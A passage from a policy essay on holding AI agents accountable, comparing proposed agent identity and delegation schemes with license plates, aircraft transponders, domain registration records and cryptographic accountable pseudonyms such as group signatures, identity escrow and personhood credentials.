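Beyer (2026), in *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, proposes that every agent's authority begin with a "human identity root," the human who is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. Under this design, an agent can pass on only part of the authority it has, and copying an agent creates no new authority. If someone withdraws permission at one step, every later step becomes invalid. If the travel company cancelled the purchasing agent's permission, all 40 sub-agents would, in principle, lose theirs.

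Beyer's rules for handovers are clearer than those of South and colleagues, but he doesn't say how to carry them out. He defines no token and no way to tell the supplier that a permission has ended, so the Lisbon sub-agent could keep using a cancelled permission. He wrote the proposal as an independent author, in an Internet-Draft that expired on October 3, 2026.

Deciding which human to name is harder. Beyer leaves it to each system to establish the root, who could be the buyer, her manager or the director who signed the contract for the agent. After the buyer leaves in March, the company would have to withdraw her permission and find someone else to take responsibility for the agent, which would give it a good opportunity to notice that nobody is monitoring the agent. But a company could also name one junior employee as the root for thousands of agents, and the records would then always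 identify a human who had no real control over them.

### Identity checks for dangerous capabilities

AI companies have started to check customers' identities before giving them full access to models that can find and exploit software flaws. The company learns who the customer is but needn't tell anyone else.

Under OpenAI's Daybreak Access program (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), models are less likely to refuse approved users' requests for security work. According to OpenAI, individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for the lower tier, Blue. The higher tier, Red, is for approved businesses, and a company administrator must submit the application.

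Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer screening like a bank's. Since October 1, 2026, they have also needed a physical security key to keep their access. The key makes it much harder for someone with a stolen password to take over a verified account. For businesses, OpenAI may review the organization rather than each employee.

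An individual can lose access by turning off the extra account security, by no longer having a suitable key or paid plan, or because of a policy decision. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. OpenAI has removed some people's access because of its own technical error, then asked them to apply again with no guarantee of success. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the ID check, being refused anyway, and finding that support had no way to take the case further, though one complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

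Anthropic at first chose organizations instead of checking individuals. In April, it gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June, it added about 150 more, which had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

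In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the top tier of a broader scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An individual applicant needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals can get only the lowest of three tiers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization for the highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids.

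Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it may remove a company that serves customers through the program without approval. Red Team Access, the middle tier, allows up to 75 users, and the top tier allows 25. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the organization is back within the limit.

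These checks establish who may use a model, but not who directed a particular action. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organization, although Anthropic asks for details only about the organization and the person applying. The two higher tiers tie access more closely to individuals. The organization must attest that it does background checks, it can add only members of the team it named, and its workspaces can't use API keys, which colleagues could share.

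OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks aren't expected to prevent all misuse. A person with a genuine passport can still attack someone, and another person may pass the checks with a fake one. But the checks give OpenAI a name to investigate and should make it harder for someone it has removed to return with a new email address.

They also leave AI companies to decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Biometric Update adds that each company sets its own criteria, without consistent rules or independent oversight. If both companies reject a small hospital's security team, the team might have to defend the hospital against attackers who use an open-weight model, which requires nobody's approval.

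### What identifying people can cost

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make people identify themselves before they speak. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax, some without her name. The state fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority." The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry policy site, quotes that line to argue against current laws on verifying internet users.

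Lower courts have applied similar reasoning online. In *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey court ruled that a company suing an anonymous poster must try to notify the poster and produce evidence for its claim before a judge will order anyone to reveal the poster's name.

These rulings would be most relevant to a law that made people identify themselves before their agents could publish an opinion or, perhaps, gather information for an article. They offer much less protection to someone whose agent books rooms, since a purchase isn't usually speech. The Supreme Court also did not rule out narrower identification rules for elections. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private website can ask for a name.

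South Korea tried a national real-name rule. From 2007, large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, usually with the registration number that the state gives each resident. Users could still post under nicknames, but their real names were on record.

In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular sites run by the same company, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. The rule wasn't the only cause of the leak, since Korean companies also collected registration numbers for other reasons, but it gave websites a legal reason to keep collecting them.

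South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the rule in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites, where the rule had little effect. It also gave weight to the risk of leaks and to the people who had stopped posting. According to one government count, the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point in the rule's first year.

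The Korean case involved comment sections, not AI agents, and a signed permission to delete a database might deter misuse better than a registered name deters insults. But the case is strong evidence that hiding a name from the public doesn't by itself make it safe.

Identity checks also exclude people who can't pass them. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others were issued documents but can't produce them, such as refugees who have lost their papers or women whose husbands keep their passports. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies for its cyber program, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These exclusions may be tolerable for a specialized hacking tool, but they would be much worse if ordinary websites required the same proof before someone's agent could fill in a benefits form.

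### The argument over unmasking bots

Civil-liberties groups are now engaged in this dispute over web crawlers, programs that automatically collect pages. In 2026 New York's legislature passed S9934A, a bill aimed at crawlers that hide who runs them. As of early August, it was awaiting the governor's decision. The digital-rights group EFF argues in *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026) that journalists and researchers need that anonymity. When the news site The Markup studied how Amazon ranks its own brands, its crawlers posed as ordinary Firefox browsers to see the results a normal customer would see. If the crawlers had identified themselves, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them something else.

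The Markup's crawlers hid both that they were automated and who ran them, so even an AI disclosure rule could have spoiled the investigation if it had applied to them. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves old web pages, similarly argues that the New York bill would harm good bots along with bad ones.

The civil-liberties groups ACLU and EPIC took a related position on human identity before the crawler bills. In their *ACLU EPIC Joint Comment on NIST Second Draft Digital Identity Guideline* (2024), they urged NIST to emphasize anonymous and pseudonymous ways of authorizing people, and to do more for those whom identity systems treat unfairly.

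AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 media brands, wrote a federal bill that would require AI crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit. EFF accepts that crawlers can overload websites and that AI may reduce publishers' readership and advertising, but wants narrower technical remedies. A website can limit requests without knowing who runs the crawler, but that doesn't help a publisher that wants to charge for its articles or sue the company taking them.

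The case for tying agents to humans is stronger when money is involved. In Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, Artem Popov of Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, argues that the problem is anonymity rather than automation, because fraud becomes nearly impossible to control when agents can open accounts and move money with no real person behind them. Sumsub's product looks for risky automated activity and can then ask for a live check that a real person is present, for example before a large payout. In the purchasing case, that check would identify the finance manager who approved the order, but not the buyer who gave the instruction. Lawfare notes a similar gap in writing, where verifying a speaker's identity doesn't show who wrote the text.

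The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a comment submitted to NIST, tries to answer the privacy objection. Its proposal would tie every agent to a real and unique human without disclosing anything else about that person, using personhood credentials (proofs that someone is a distinct human) and a different pseudonym for each service. The proposal would also limit each permission to a purpose the human had declared, so a hidden command in a web page couldn't extend it.

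This is a much better design for privacy than showing every website a name, but its safety still depends on whether anyone keeps a record linking the pseudonyms to the person. Korean users had nicknames too, and governments as well as hackers might want such a record. Democracy Without Borders cites a Washington Post investigation into the US Department of Homeland Security's demands that online services identify people who had criticized the government. The department used administrative subpoenas, which it can issue without a judge's prior approval.

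## License plates, aircraft transponders and domain registration

License plates, aircraft transponders and domain names all show the public an identifier, while a separate record lists the registered owner. All three systems have been attacked, sued over and redesigned, so they offer some evidence about how a similar system for AI agents might work.

### License plates

Anyone nearby can read a car's plate. In the United States, the state motor vehicle department keeps a record of the owner's name and address. Many states used to give these details to almost anyone who asked. In 1989 a man obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer killed her at her home after a detective agency he had paid got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Partly in response, Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994.

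The act bars states from releasing personal information in these records except for 14 uses listed in the U.S. Code. Suppose a driver hits Sarah's parked car and leaves, but a neighbor writes down the plate. The police can look up the owner. So can Sarah's insurer, because investigating claims is a permitted use, and so can a lawyer preparing to sue. A licensed private investigator can too, for any permitted use. The act doesn't require any of them to get a judge's approval first, or require the state to tell the owner that someone asked. The rules are stricter for photographs, Social Security numbers and medical information.

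The system relies heavily on people being honest about why they want a name. Lying to get a record is illegal, and most recipients who pass the information on must keep track of who received it and why for five years. But these rules mostly help after someone has misused the information. Lawyers in South Carolina used the exception for court cases to get the details of thousands of car buyers, then wrote to them looking for clients. The Supreme Court decided in *Maracich v. Spears* (2013) that the exception doesn't cover this, years after the letters were sent.

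#### When cameras read every plate

The 1994 act protects the record linked to a license plate, but anyone can still photograph the plate. An automated plate reader photographs each passing car, converts the plate number to text, and stores it with the time and place.

One license plate reading reveals very little. But if cameras record Sarah's car on the same street every night, near the same office on weekdays, and outside a cancer clinic every other Tuesday, whoever holds the readings can work out where she lives, and probably who she is, without using the state's records. Location histories are very distinctive. In a 2013 study of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people.

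Nearly all of these readings are of cars that nobody is looking for. California's state auditor reported in 2020 that the Los Angeles police had stored 320 million plate images, 99.9% of which showed vehicles that weren't on a wanted list at the time.

Plate readings also make it easy to follow someone whose name is already known. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Limits on who can look up a plate's owner wouldn't have protected her, because the officers already knew who she was and were trying to find her location.

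#### Missing and cloned plates

A car with no plate is easy to notice, and a police officer can stop it and question the driver, but a cloned plate is harder to spot. A thief copies the number from another car, ideally one of the same model and color, so the number a camera reads matches a valid record and the innocent owner gets the fine. London's transport authority canceled about 37,000 penalties for suspected plate cloning in 2023, up from about 22,000 in 2021, according to figures obtained by the British motoring company RAC.

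Cameras can help to catch cloned plates. If one camera reads a plate in London and another reads the same plate in Leeds 20 minutes later, at least one of the two plates is false. But this check only works if the police keep readings of ordinary cars, which threatens everyone's privacy.

### Aircraft

An aircraft has a registration mark painted on its body, often called a tail number, and a 24-bit address that its transponder sends by radio. Twenty-four bits allow about 16.8 million addresses, enough for each aircraft in the world to have its own. In the United States, anyone can calculate either identifier from the other.

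Since 2020, aircraft in most busy US airspace have had to broadcast this address and their position about once a second, without encryption, through a system called ADS-B. A receiver costs less than $100, and volunteers around the world pool their data to make live maps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the owner's name in a registry that was long open to everyone. FLYING's *FAA to Restrict Access to Aircraft Registration Database* reports that people have combined the tracking data with the registry to find aircraft owners and send them anonymous threats.

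The FAA offers aircraft owners several kinds of privacy, the weakest of which only removes an aircraft from the FAA's own data feed. The aircraft still broadcasts its signal, so volunteers' receivers still pick it up.

Private aircraft owners can also ask the FAA to keep their names and addresses off its websites, an option required by a 2024 law (FAA, 2025). Jack Sweeney, a student known for publishing the movements of Elon Musk's jet, doubts that this will hide much. His *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* argues that people can still request ownership records under freedom-of-information law or find the data elsewhere. The law gave the FAA until May 16, 2026 to set up its procedure, but on July 31 aviation groups were still asking the agency for more consultation in a letter, AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026).

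#### Temporary addresses

The most interesting option changes the broadcast itself. According to the FAA's *ADS-B Privacy*, an owner can get a temporary address as follows:

1. The owner gives the FAA the aircraft's registration, contact details and proof that its transponder works properly.
2. The owner gets a substitute call sign from a company that has a security agreement with the FAA, so that radio calls don't give the aircraft away.
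3. The FAA checks that it has no open enforcement case involving the aircraft. If it approves the request, it sends a temporary address within 10 business days.
4. The owner programs the address into the transponder, flies, and sends the FAA a report within 30 days to show that it works.
5. After 20 days the owner can ask for a different address, or can keep the first one indefinitely.

The FAA's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2019) explains that the temporary addresses come from a block of 50,000 that the public registry doesn't assign to anyone. Strangers can still follow the aircraft on a map, but they can't look up its owner. Air traffic control works as before. The FAA can still identify the aircraft and its operator when the military, the Department of Homeland Security or local police ask for security reasons, and the link between address and aircraft is exempt from freedom-of-information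 requests.

An observer can often get around this. If someone at the airport sees the tail number as the aircraft takes off, they can match it to the temporary address on their receiver. An aircraft can use only one temporary address at a time and can't change it in flight, so a single match exposes every trip until the next change. It must also return to its permanent address whenever it leaves US-managed airspace. If a jet lands in New York from London under its permanent address and leaves the same hangar the next day under a temporary one, an observer can probably link the two addresses.

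*Classi-Fly* (2019) concludes that random addresses are the most effective defense against tracking, and that removing aircraft from popular websites or registering them to shell companies doesn't work against someone with their own receivers. It says random addresses could defeat tracking if all aircraft worldwide used them and also hid their registrations. If only a few owners do this, there are few aircraft to confuse theirs with. The addresses also need to be hard to predict. *Analyzing Privacy Breaches in the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS)* (2017) describes earlier research on a standard randomization method in which one address was enough to calculate the ones that followed.

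#### Missing and false aircraft identities

An aircraft that stops broadcasting can still appear on radar, and it eventually has to land. The FAA watches for aircraft that use a temporary address assigned to another aircraft, or one the FAA never assigned, and can revoke the owner's privacy address. But the broadcasts carry no digital signature, so someone with a radio transmitter can copy an address or fake the signal of an aircraft that doesn't exist.

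The registry can also be correct and still not help. A trust company acting for foreign owners registered more than 1,000 aircraft to post office boxes in Onalaska, a small Texas town with no airport. Some of the planes carried cocaine. In 2023, a federal jury convicted the woman who ran the company. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found that the FAA mostly took applicants' word for who they were.

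#### Drones

Most drones that need registration in the United States must now broadcast Remote ID, which people nearby can receive on a phone. The message contains either the drone's serial number or a session ID, a random code that lasts for one flight. The public can't look up the owner from either, but the FAA can, and it can tell the police. A neighbor can recognize the same drone on a later flight if it broadcasts its serial number, but not if it uses session IDs. The FAA's 2021 rule allowed session IDs but left the details of issuing them to a later policy.

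A session ID only partly protects a pilot's privacy, because drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the location of the controls. A photographer who flies from her garden reveals her address even if her drone uses a session ID. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the Remote ID rule, partly because it thought pilots generally can't expect their location to be private during a flight.

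Police have also had trouble using Remote ID. The GAO reported in 2024 that the officers it interviewed knew little about it, and that the FAA had no timetable for a system that would give police registration details.

### Domain names

A domain name is public because people need it to reach a website. The registrar, the company that sold the domain, holds the customer's details. ICANN, a nonprofit, sets the rules for registrars that sell generic domains such as .com, while country domains such as Denmark's .dk have their own rules.

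For most of the web's history, anyone could look up a domain owner's name, postal address, email and phone number in a public directory called WHOIS. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A week earlier, ICANN had issued temporary rules that let registrars hide most personal data. Many registrars hid it for customers everywhere, including companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect. This was easier than sorting out which customers the law covered.

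Some owners were already paying to hide their details. A privacy service puts substitute contact details in the directory, but the customer is still the registered owner. A proxy service is itself the registered owner and lets the customer use the domain. According to ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026), the disclosure rules apply to a name hidden by a privacy service. But if the directory already shows a proxy's full details, ICANN treats a complaint as out of scope, and the person asking has to try the proxy instead.

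#### Asking for the name

If the signature on the Lisbon sub-agent's requests led to an unfamiliar domain whose website didn't name a company, the room supplier could ask the registrar who owns the domain. Under ICANN's Registration Data Policy, in force since August 21, 2025, registrars must explain on their websites how to make such a request, and they must give reasons if they refuse one. They can't accept requests only from the police. If the requested information is personal data, the registrar usually has to weigh the supplier's reasons against the owner's privacy.

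If the registrar refuses, the supplier has little recourse. ICANN's *Enforcement of Nonpublic Registration Data Disclosure Request Requirements* (2026) says ICANN can check whether a registrar followed the procedure but can't re-examine its decision. In the first eight months, ICANN opened 29 investigations. Fifteen companies then corrected their published instructions, and three changed how they review and answer requests.

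ICANN also runs a central form, the Registration Data Request Service, which passes requests to registrars that have chosen to take part. Its two-year pilot ended in November 2025, with these results from ICANN (2026):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Domains that people looked up | more than 40,400 |
| Requests for the owner's data | more than 3,700 |
| Approved | 26% |
| Denied | 55% |
| Partly approved, or already public | 19% |
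| Share of generic domains covered at the end | 46% |

The denial rate is probably misleadingly high. The most common reason for a denial was an incomplete request. Tucows, a large registrar that left the pilot, says on its OpenSRS site that many requests came from its own customers looking for help, and that the system made it record these as denials. The low number of requests doesn't prove that few people wanted names, since people can still ask registrars directly. But direct requests have fallen too, at least at Tucows. According to OpenSRS's *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*, Tucows received just over 2,000 requests in 2018 and just under 500 in 2025, including those made through the ICANN pilot.

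The service is also slow. According to the *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) from the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, approvals took an average of 6.25 days and denials 9.49 days, though the median approval in mid-2024 took only two days. The service warns people not to rely on it in emergencies and gives them a list of registrars' contacts instead, but registrars say the list isn't suitable for emergencies either. If a proxy service owns the domain, finding the customer usually means starting again with a second request, because the GNSO committee knew of only two registrars that used the system to reveal customers behind their own proxies.

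Nobody verified the identity of people requesting domain registration data. Some people wrongly labeled their requests as coming from law enforcement, and registrars had to work out for themselves which ones were genuine. Identity checks would help with this, but some committee members worried about real police officers from countries with weak human-rights protections. Such an officer could pass the check while looking for a dissident.

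Murphy's *RDRS may not be dead* (2025), a collection of trade-press reports, estimates that each RDRS request in the first year cost ICANN about $300 in running costs, and that each approved request cost over $3,000 with development included. Most of the money went on staff and building the system, so greater use would have lowered the cost per request. ICANN's board has extended the service to December 2027 while it discusses a replacement, according to Dreyfus' *How will ICANN's Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) reshape access* (2026).

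#### When the name is false

The name on a domain registration may be made up. In a study for ICANN published in 2010, the research group NORC tried to confirm the details of about 1,400 domains and found that only 23% of the records were fully accurate. Many of the others had minor faults, such as an incomplete address, which don't show that the owner lied.

Contact details were much less reliable for domains registered by criminals. A 2013 study by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, also for ICANN, found that people who registered domains for harmful purposes rarely left contact details that worked. Some hid behind privacy or proxy services and others gave false information, but investigators usually couldn't reach either group. Forcing proxies to disclose their customers would therefore often have produced another false name.

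These figures are old, partly because of redaction. ICANN used to test samples of public records for accuracy, but paused the program after most of the data was redacted under the GDPR. It still counts complaints, and in 2025 it received 778 about inaccurate data from complainants it classed as "Other", but people can't easily report a false address they can't see.

Article 28 of NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, requires registrars and the registries that run each domain ending to collect accurate registration details and have procedures for verifying them. They must also publish data that isn't personal, such as a company's name, and answer justified requests for data within 72 hours. EU countries had to put this into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't fully done so. The directive's preamble suggests checking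 at least one way of contacting the owner, which wouldn't catch a false name registered with a working email address.

Denmark's registry went further in late 2017, when it began checking the identities of new .dk owners. It reported that the share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeits fell from nearly 7% to under 1% within about two years. This is encouraging evidence for verification, although some of the sellers probably moved to a different domain ending.

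### How well the comparison works for agents

| | License plates (US) | Aircraft (US) | Generic domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the identifier | A metal plate | A painted mark and a radio broadcast | The domain name |
| Who can read it | Anyone nearby, and camera networks | Anyone with a receiver | Anyone online |
| Who holds the name | State motor vehicle department | FAA | Registrar, or a proxy service |
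| Who may get the name | People with one of 14 permitted uses | Anyone, unless the owner has asked for privacy | Anyone with a reason the registrar accepts |
| If the identifier is missing | Police can stop the car | Radar may still show the aircraft | The website has no domain to lead people to it |
| If the identifier or name is false | An innocent owner gets the fine | The FAA may investigate, but the record may lead to a post office box | The registrar may suspend the domain, but the person often can't be found |

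Chan and colleagues note that a tail number links an aircraft to its history of incidents and maintenance, and suggest that an agent's ID could do something similar. The record is useful for a Boeing 747 because the plane flies for decades and is too expensive to discard after a bad inspection. It would be much less useful for the Lisbon sub-agent, which the travel company could replace in seconds.

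Unlike AI agents, cars and aircraft also have a physical body to check an identifier against. An inspector who suspects a false plate can compare it with the vehicle identification number stamped on the car's frame.

The best test for cloned license plates also fails for AI agents, because an agent can run as many copies at once. If the same plate appears in London and Leeds within 20 minutes, at least one of the cars must have a false plate. But a key that appears in 40 cities in the same second may be stolen, or it may belong to the travel company's purchasing agent.

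The FAA can require an aircraft to switch back to its permanent transponder address before it leaves US-managed airspace, because somebody has to fly it across the boundary. An AI agent, by contrast, can send requests to services in ten countries at once, and there may be no authority that all ten trust to keep the record of who is behind it.

Domains are much more like AI agents. They are cheap, software can register them in bulk, and the buyer can be almost anywhere. About 392.5 million were registered in early 2026, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 392.5 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q1 2026* (2026). An owner can create any number of subdomains without telling the registrar, much as the purchasing agent created 40 sub-agents. Criminals also put harmful pages on websites they have hacked, so a correct registration record may identify another victim, as it would if someone hijacked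 the travel company's agent.

Still, unlike an agent, a domain depends on a central database. The registry for .com can stop any .com name from working without knowing who owns it. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have also required registrars to act when they have good evidence that a domain is being used for phishing or malware. Nobody has similar power over an agent running on an attacker's own computer. A registry of agents would have it only if the services that agents use could detect and refuse unregistered ones.

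The domain system also shows that a careful procedure can name only a small number of registrants. ICANN's pilot produced about 960 full approvals in two years. That may be enough for trademark disputes, which were the largest category of requests, but it would be far too few if agents caused hundreds of disputes a day. Deciding the easy cases automatically would help, but it might reveal names that a human reviewer would have protected.

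Plate readers may be the most important warning for agent IDs, because they turned license plates into records of people's movements. Police had to buy and install cameras to do this, but websites already log their visitors, so any lasting agent ID would start producing a history immediately. A company that filters traffic for many websites could collect much of that history in one place. Restricting access to the name behind the ID wouldn't prevent this, just as the 1994 Driver's Privacy Protection Act doesn't prevent plate readers from tracking a car.

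Changing an agent's identifier takes almost no effort, which is an advantage over cars and aircraft. Sarah's assistant could use a different cryptographic pseudonym at every website, while an aircraft owner has to wait 20 days for a new address. But the rest of the message can still identify her, as it does for the drone pilot. If the assistant has groceries delivered to her home and then orders from a pharmacy, the two shops can link the orders by her home address, even though the pseudonyms differ.

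## Pseudonyms that can be reached and held to account

Suppose the Lisbon sub-agent belonged to a travel consultant who works alone from home. She has good reason to keep her name and address out of every supplier's logs, and the supplier has good reason to want her agent stopped and its losses repaid. An accountable pseudonym is meant to satisfy both of them. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It lasts long enough to carry a record.
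2. Messages to it reach someone able to act.
3. Services can cut it off.
4. Someone can learn the holder's name under a procedure set in advance.

If the consultant's agent used a new pseudonym for every booking, the supplier couldn't link one booking to the next. It couldn't use 200 trouble-free orders as a reason to trust her with larger ones, and blocking the pseudonym used to delete the reservations wouldn't stop the agent from returning under another.

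If nobody answers messages to the pseudonym, the supplier can protect only itself, though the agent may be making the same mistake at three other suppliers while the consultant sleeps. Chan and colleagues argue for agent IDs partly because it may otherwise be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. A forwarding address that leads to an unread inbox doesn't make the consultant reachable. A license plate wouldn't either, because a passer-by can't use it to message the driver.

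Unless someone can cut off the pseudonym, the deletion requests can keep arriving even after the supplier complains. The consultant also needs this safeguard in case someone steals her key.

An agent's operator can ignore a bill for damages if nobody can learn her name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that people can watch, rate and restrict an agent, but that this gives the victim of a fraud or a broken contract nobody to sue. A deposit could cover small losses without identifying the operator, but probably not several thousand lost reservations.

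### One pseudonym per organization

In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) proposed that people use a different pseudonym with each organization, so that organizations couldn't combine their records about a person. He explained the idea using paper and envelopes.

The consultant writes all her pseudonyms on one slip of paper, each in a zone assigned to one organization. She seals the slip in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and a window that shows only the pseudonym she uses at her bank. The bank stamps a repeating pattern across the envelope to mean "good credit," and the carbon copies the pattern onto the slip. She then moves the slip to a new envelope, whose window shows only the pseudonym she uses with the supplier and the part of the pattern next to it. The supplier learns that this customer has good credit. Even if the bank and the supplier share their records, they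 can't tell that their two pseudonyms are on the same slip. The digital version uses numbers instead of paper.

She could still cheat by preparing ten slips. To prevent this, Chaum proposed an "is-a-person" organization that would take a thumbprint, check that it wasn't already on file, and sign only one slip per person. Other organizations would refuse slips without this signature. The is-a-person organization would hold everyone's thumbprints but couldn't link them to any pseudonym.

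When people use a separate pseudonym with each service, bad behavior at one doesn't show up at the next. Chaum suggested that organizations regularly issue "no serious abuse" credentials, which people could transfer to their other pseudonyms. Other organizations might refuse to serve someone without one. This gives each organization a lot of power, since one supplier's mistake could shut the consultant out of many services. Chaum therefore wanted people to have time to clear up errors and, if necessary, a formal grievance procedure.

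He also described a way to reach the holder of a pseudonym without knowing who she is. The system broadcasts a coded message to everyone, and only the holder can decode it. A simpler option is for an agent's owner to use a company that forwards messages to her. Neither method ensures that she reads them, so the issuer of the pseudonym would need to set a deadline for replies and suspend holders who miss it.

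Chaum's pseudonyms can meet the first three conditions, but they are designed not to meet the fourth. No organization or group of organizations could work out the consultant's name from her pseudonyms.

### Adding a way to learn the name

Group signatures, which date from 1991, add a way to identify the signer. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf. Outsiders can check that some member signed it but can't tell which one. The group's manager can open the signature to identify the signer. If an association of travel consultants ran such a group, the supplier would know that a member's agent had sent the request, but only the association could find out which member's.

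The manager in this arrangement both admits members and can expose them. Kilian and Petrank (1997), in *Identity Escrow*, gave the second power to a separate party. In their system, a person gives a gatekeeper information that would let an authorized third party identify her. The gatekeeper can't identify her from it, but gets a guarantee that the third party could.

Kilian and Petrank give the example of a parking garage. On an ordinary night, the operator needs to know only that each driver is allowed in. If someone is murdered there, the police have a good reason to ask who was inside. Without escrow, the operator would have to record every driver's name in advance or accept that it might never find out. Kilian and Petrank argue that escrow can therefore increase privacy, because organizations that can't get more information later tend to collect everything at the start.

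*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes a credential system that makes opening optional. The consultant could show her credential as often as she liked without involving the issuer, and nobody could link one showing to another. For each transaction, she and the supplier could agree on the conditions for opening, or agree that nobody could ever open it.

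The system offers a "global" opening, which reveals the holder's identity, and a "local" one, which reveals only the pseudonym she uses with the organization that issued her credential. If the consultants' association were the issuer, it could warn or suspend the member without giving the supplier her name.

The anonymity in these systems is too strong for an accountable pseudonym. If two signatures by the same member look unrelated, the supplier can't tell whether 40 bad requests came from one consultant or 40, and can't block one consultant without blocking the whole association. The system therefore also needs to give each member a fixed pseudonym for each service. The consultant's software can calculate it from a secret number and the service's name, so she has the same pseudonym every time she visits that supplier and unrelated-looking ones everywhere else.

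### From issue to opening

A simplified system that combines these ideas would work like this:

1. **Issue.** The consultant shows an issuer her passport. Her software chooses a secret number x and sends the issuer Y = gˣ, where g is a public number. The calculation uses remainders after division by a huge prime number, so working back from Y to x is practically impossible. The issuer records Y beside her name and signs a credential for x without learning x.
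2. **Signing.** Her agent's software signs a request with her pseudonym for that supplier and seals Y for the opener, the party that can reveal names. The opener has a secret key k and has published K = gᵏ. The software chooses a fresh random number r and attaches A = gʳ and B = Kʳ × Y. It also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that the pseudonym and the sealed Y belong to the same valid credential.
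3. **Verification.** The supplier checks the proof using the issuer's and opener's public keys. It now knows that this is the same customer as last week and that the opener could identify her, but it can't read Y.
4. **Revocation.** The supplier can block the pseudonym immediately. The issuer can refuse to renew the credential, which ends the holder's pseudonyms at every service once it expires.
5. **Opening.** The supplier sends A, B and its evidence to the opener. If the evidence meets the agreed conditions, the opener calculates B ÷ Aᵏ. Because Aᵏ and Kʳ are both equal to gʳᵏ, this leaves Y, and the issuer looks up the name beside it.

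Camenisch and Lysyanskaya call the last step "revocation," although in most identity systems revoking a credential means canceling it. Their version also ties the text of the agreed conditions to the sealed value, so the opener can tell if someone has changed the conditions.

Opening can fail even when everyone agrees that it should happen. In Kilian and Petrank's main design, the opener recovers only Y, so it can't get a name if the issuer refuses to help or has gone out of business. The issuer could keep sending its list of names to the opener, but then the opener alone would hold everything needed to identify people. Kilian and Petrank note that some users might prefer the extra obstacle to being identified.

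If every service checks a central list before accepting an agent, a canceled credential stops working almost at once. But according to Biometric Update, the identity company Indicio objects that whoever runs the list would see every booking and could charge for each check, and that an outage would stop the agents from working. Credentials that expire after a day avoid these problems, but a bad agent could keep working until its credential expires.

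### Personhood credentials and agents

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) updates Chaum's "is-a-person" signature for an internet where AI can convincingly pass as human. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without saying who. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder gets a separate pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to use the credential to link those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services share all their data. The credential expires, or the holder has to prove regularly that she still has it, which makes it harder to sell or steal.

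Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one could track people or exclude them. A service that accepted five issuers might therefore let one person open five accounts. That is still a tighter limit than requiring an email address for each account, because a person can collect email addresses almost indefinitely.

They also suggest that people use these credentials to vouch for agents. If the consultant ignored harm that her agent caused, a service could suspend her pseudonym, and for a time she could not vouch for another agent there. A service could also see that several agents act for the same person. This would help an auction site catch a buyer whose agents pose as separate bidders and make very low offers to convince the seller that the item is worth little.

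A personhood credential by itself meets two of the four conditions. It lasts and services can cut it off, but it doesn't provide a contact address or a name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim has to be able to identify the person behind an agent in order to sue, and that the credential doesn't make this possible. To meet the other two conditions, it would need a forwarding address and an opening procedure.

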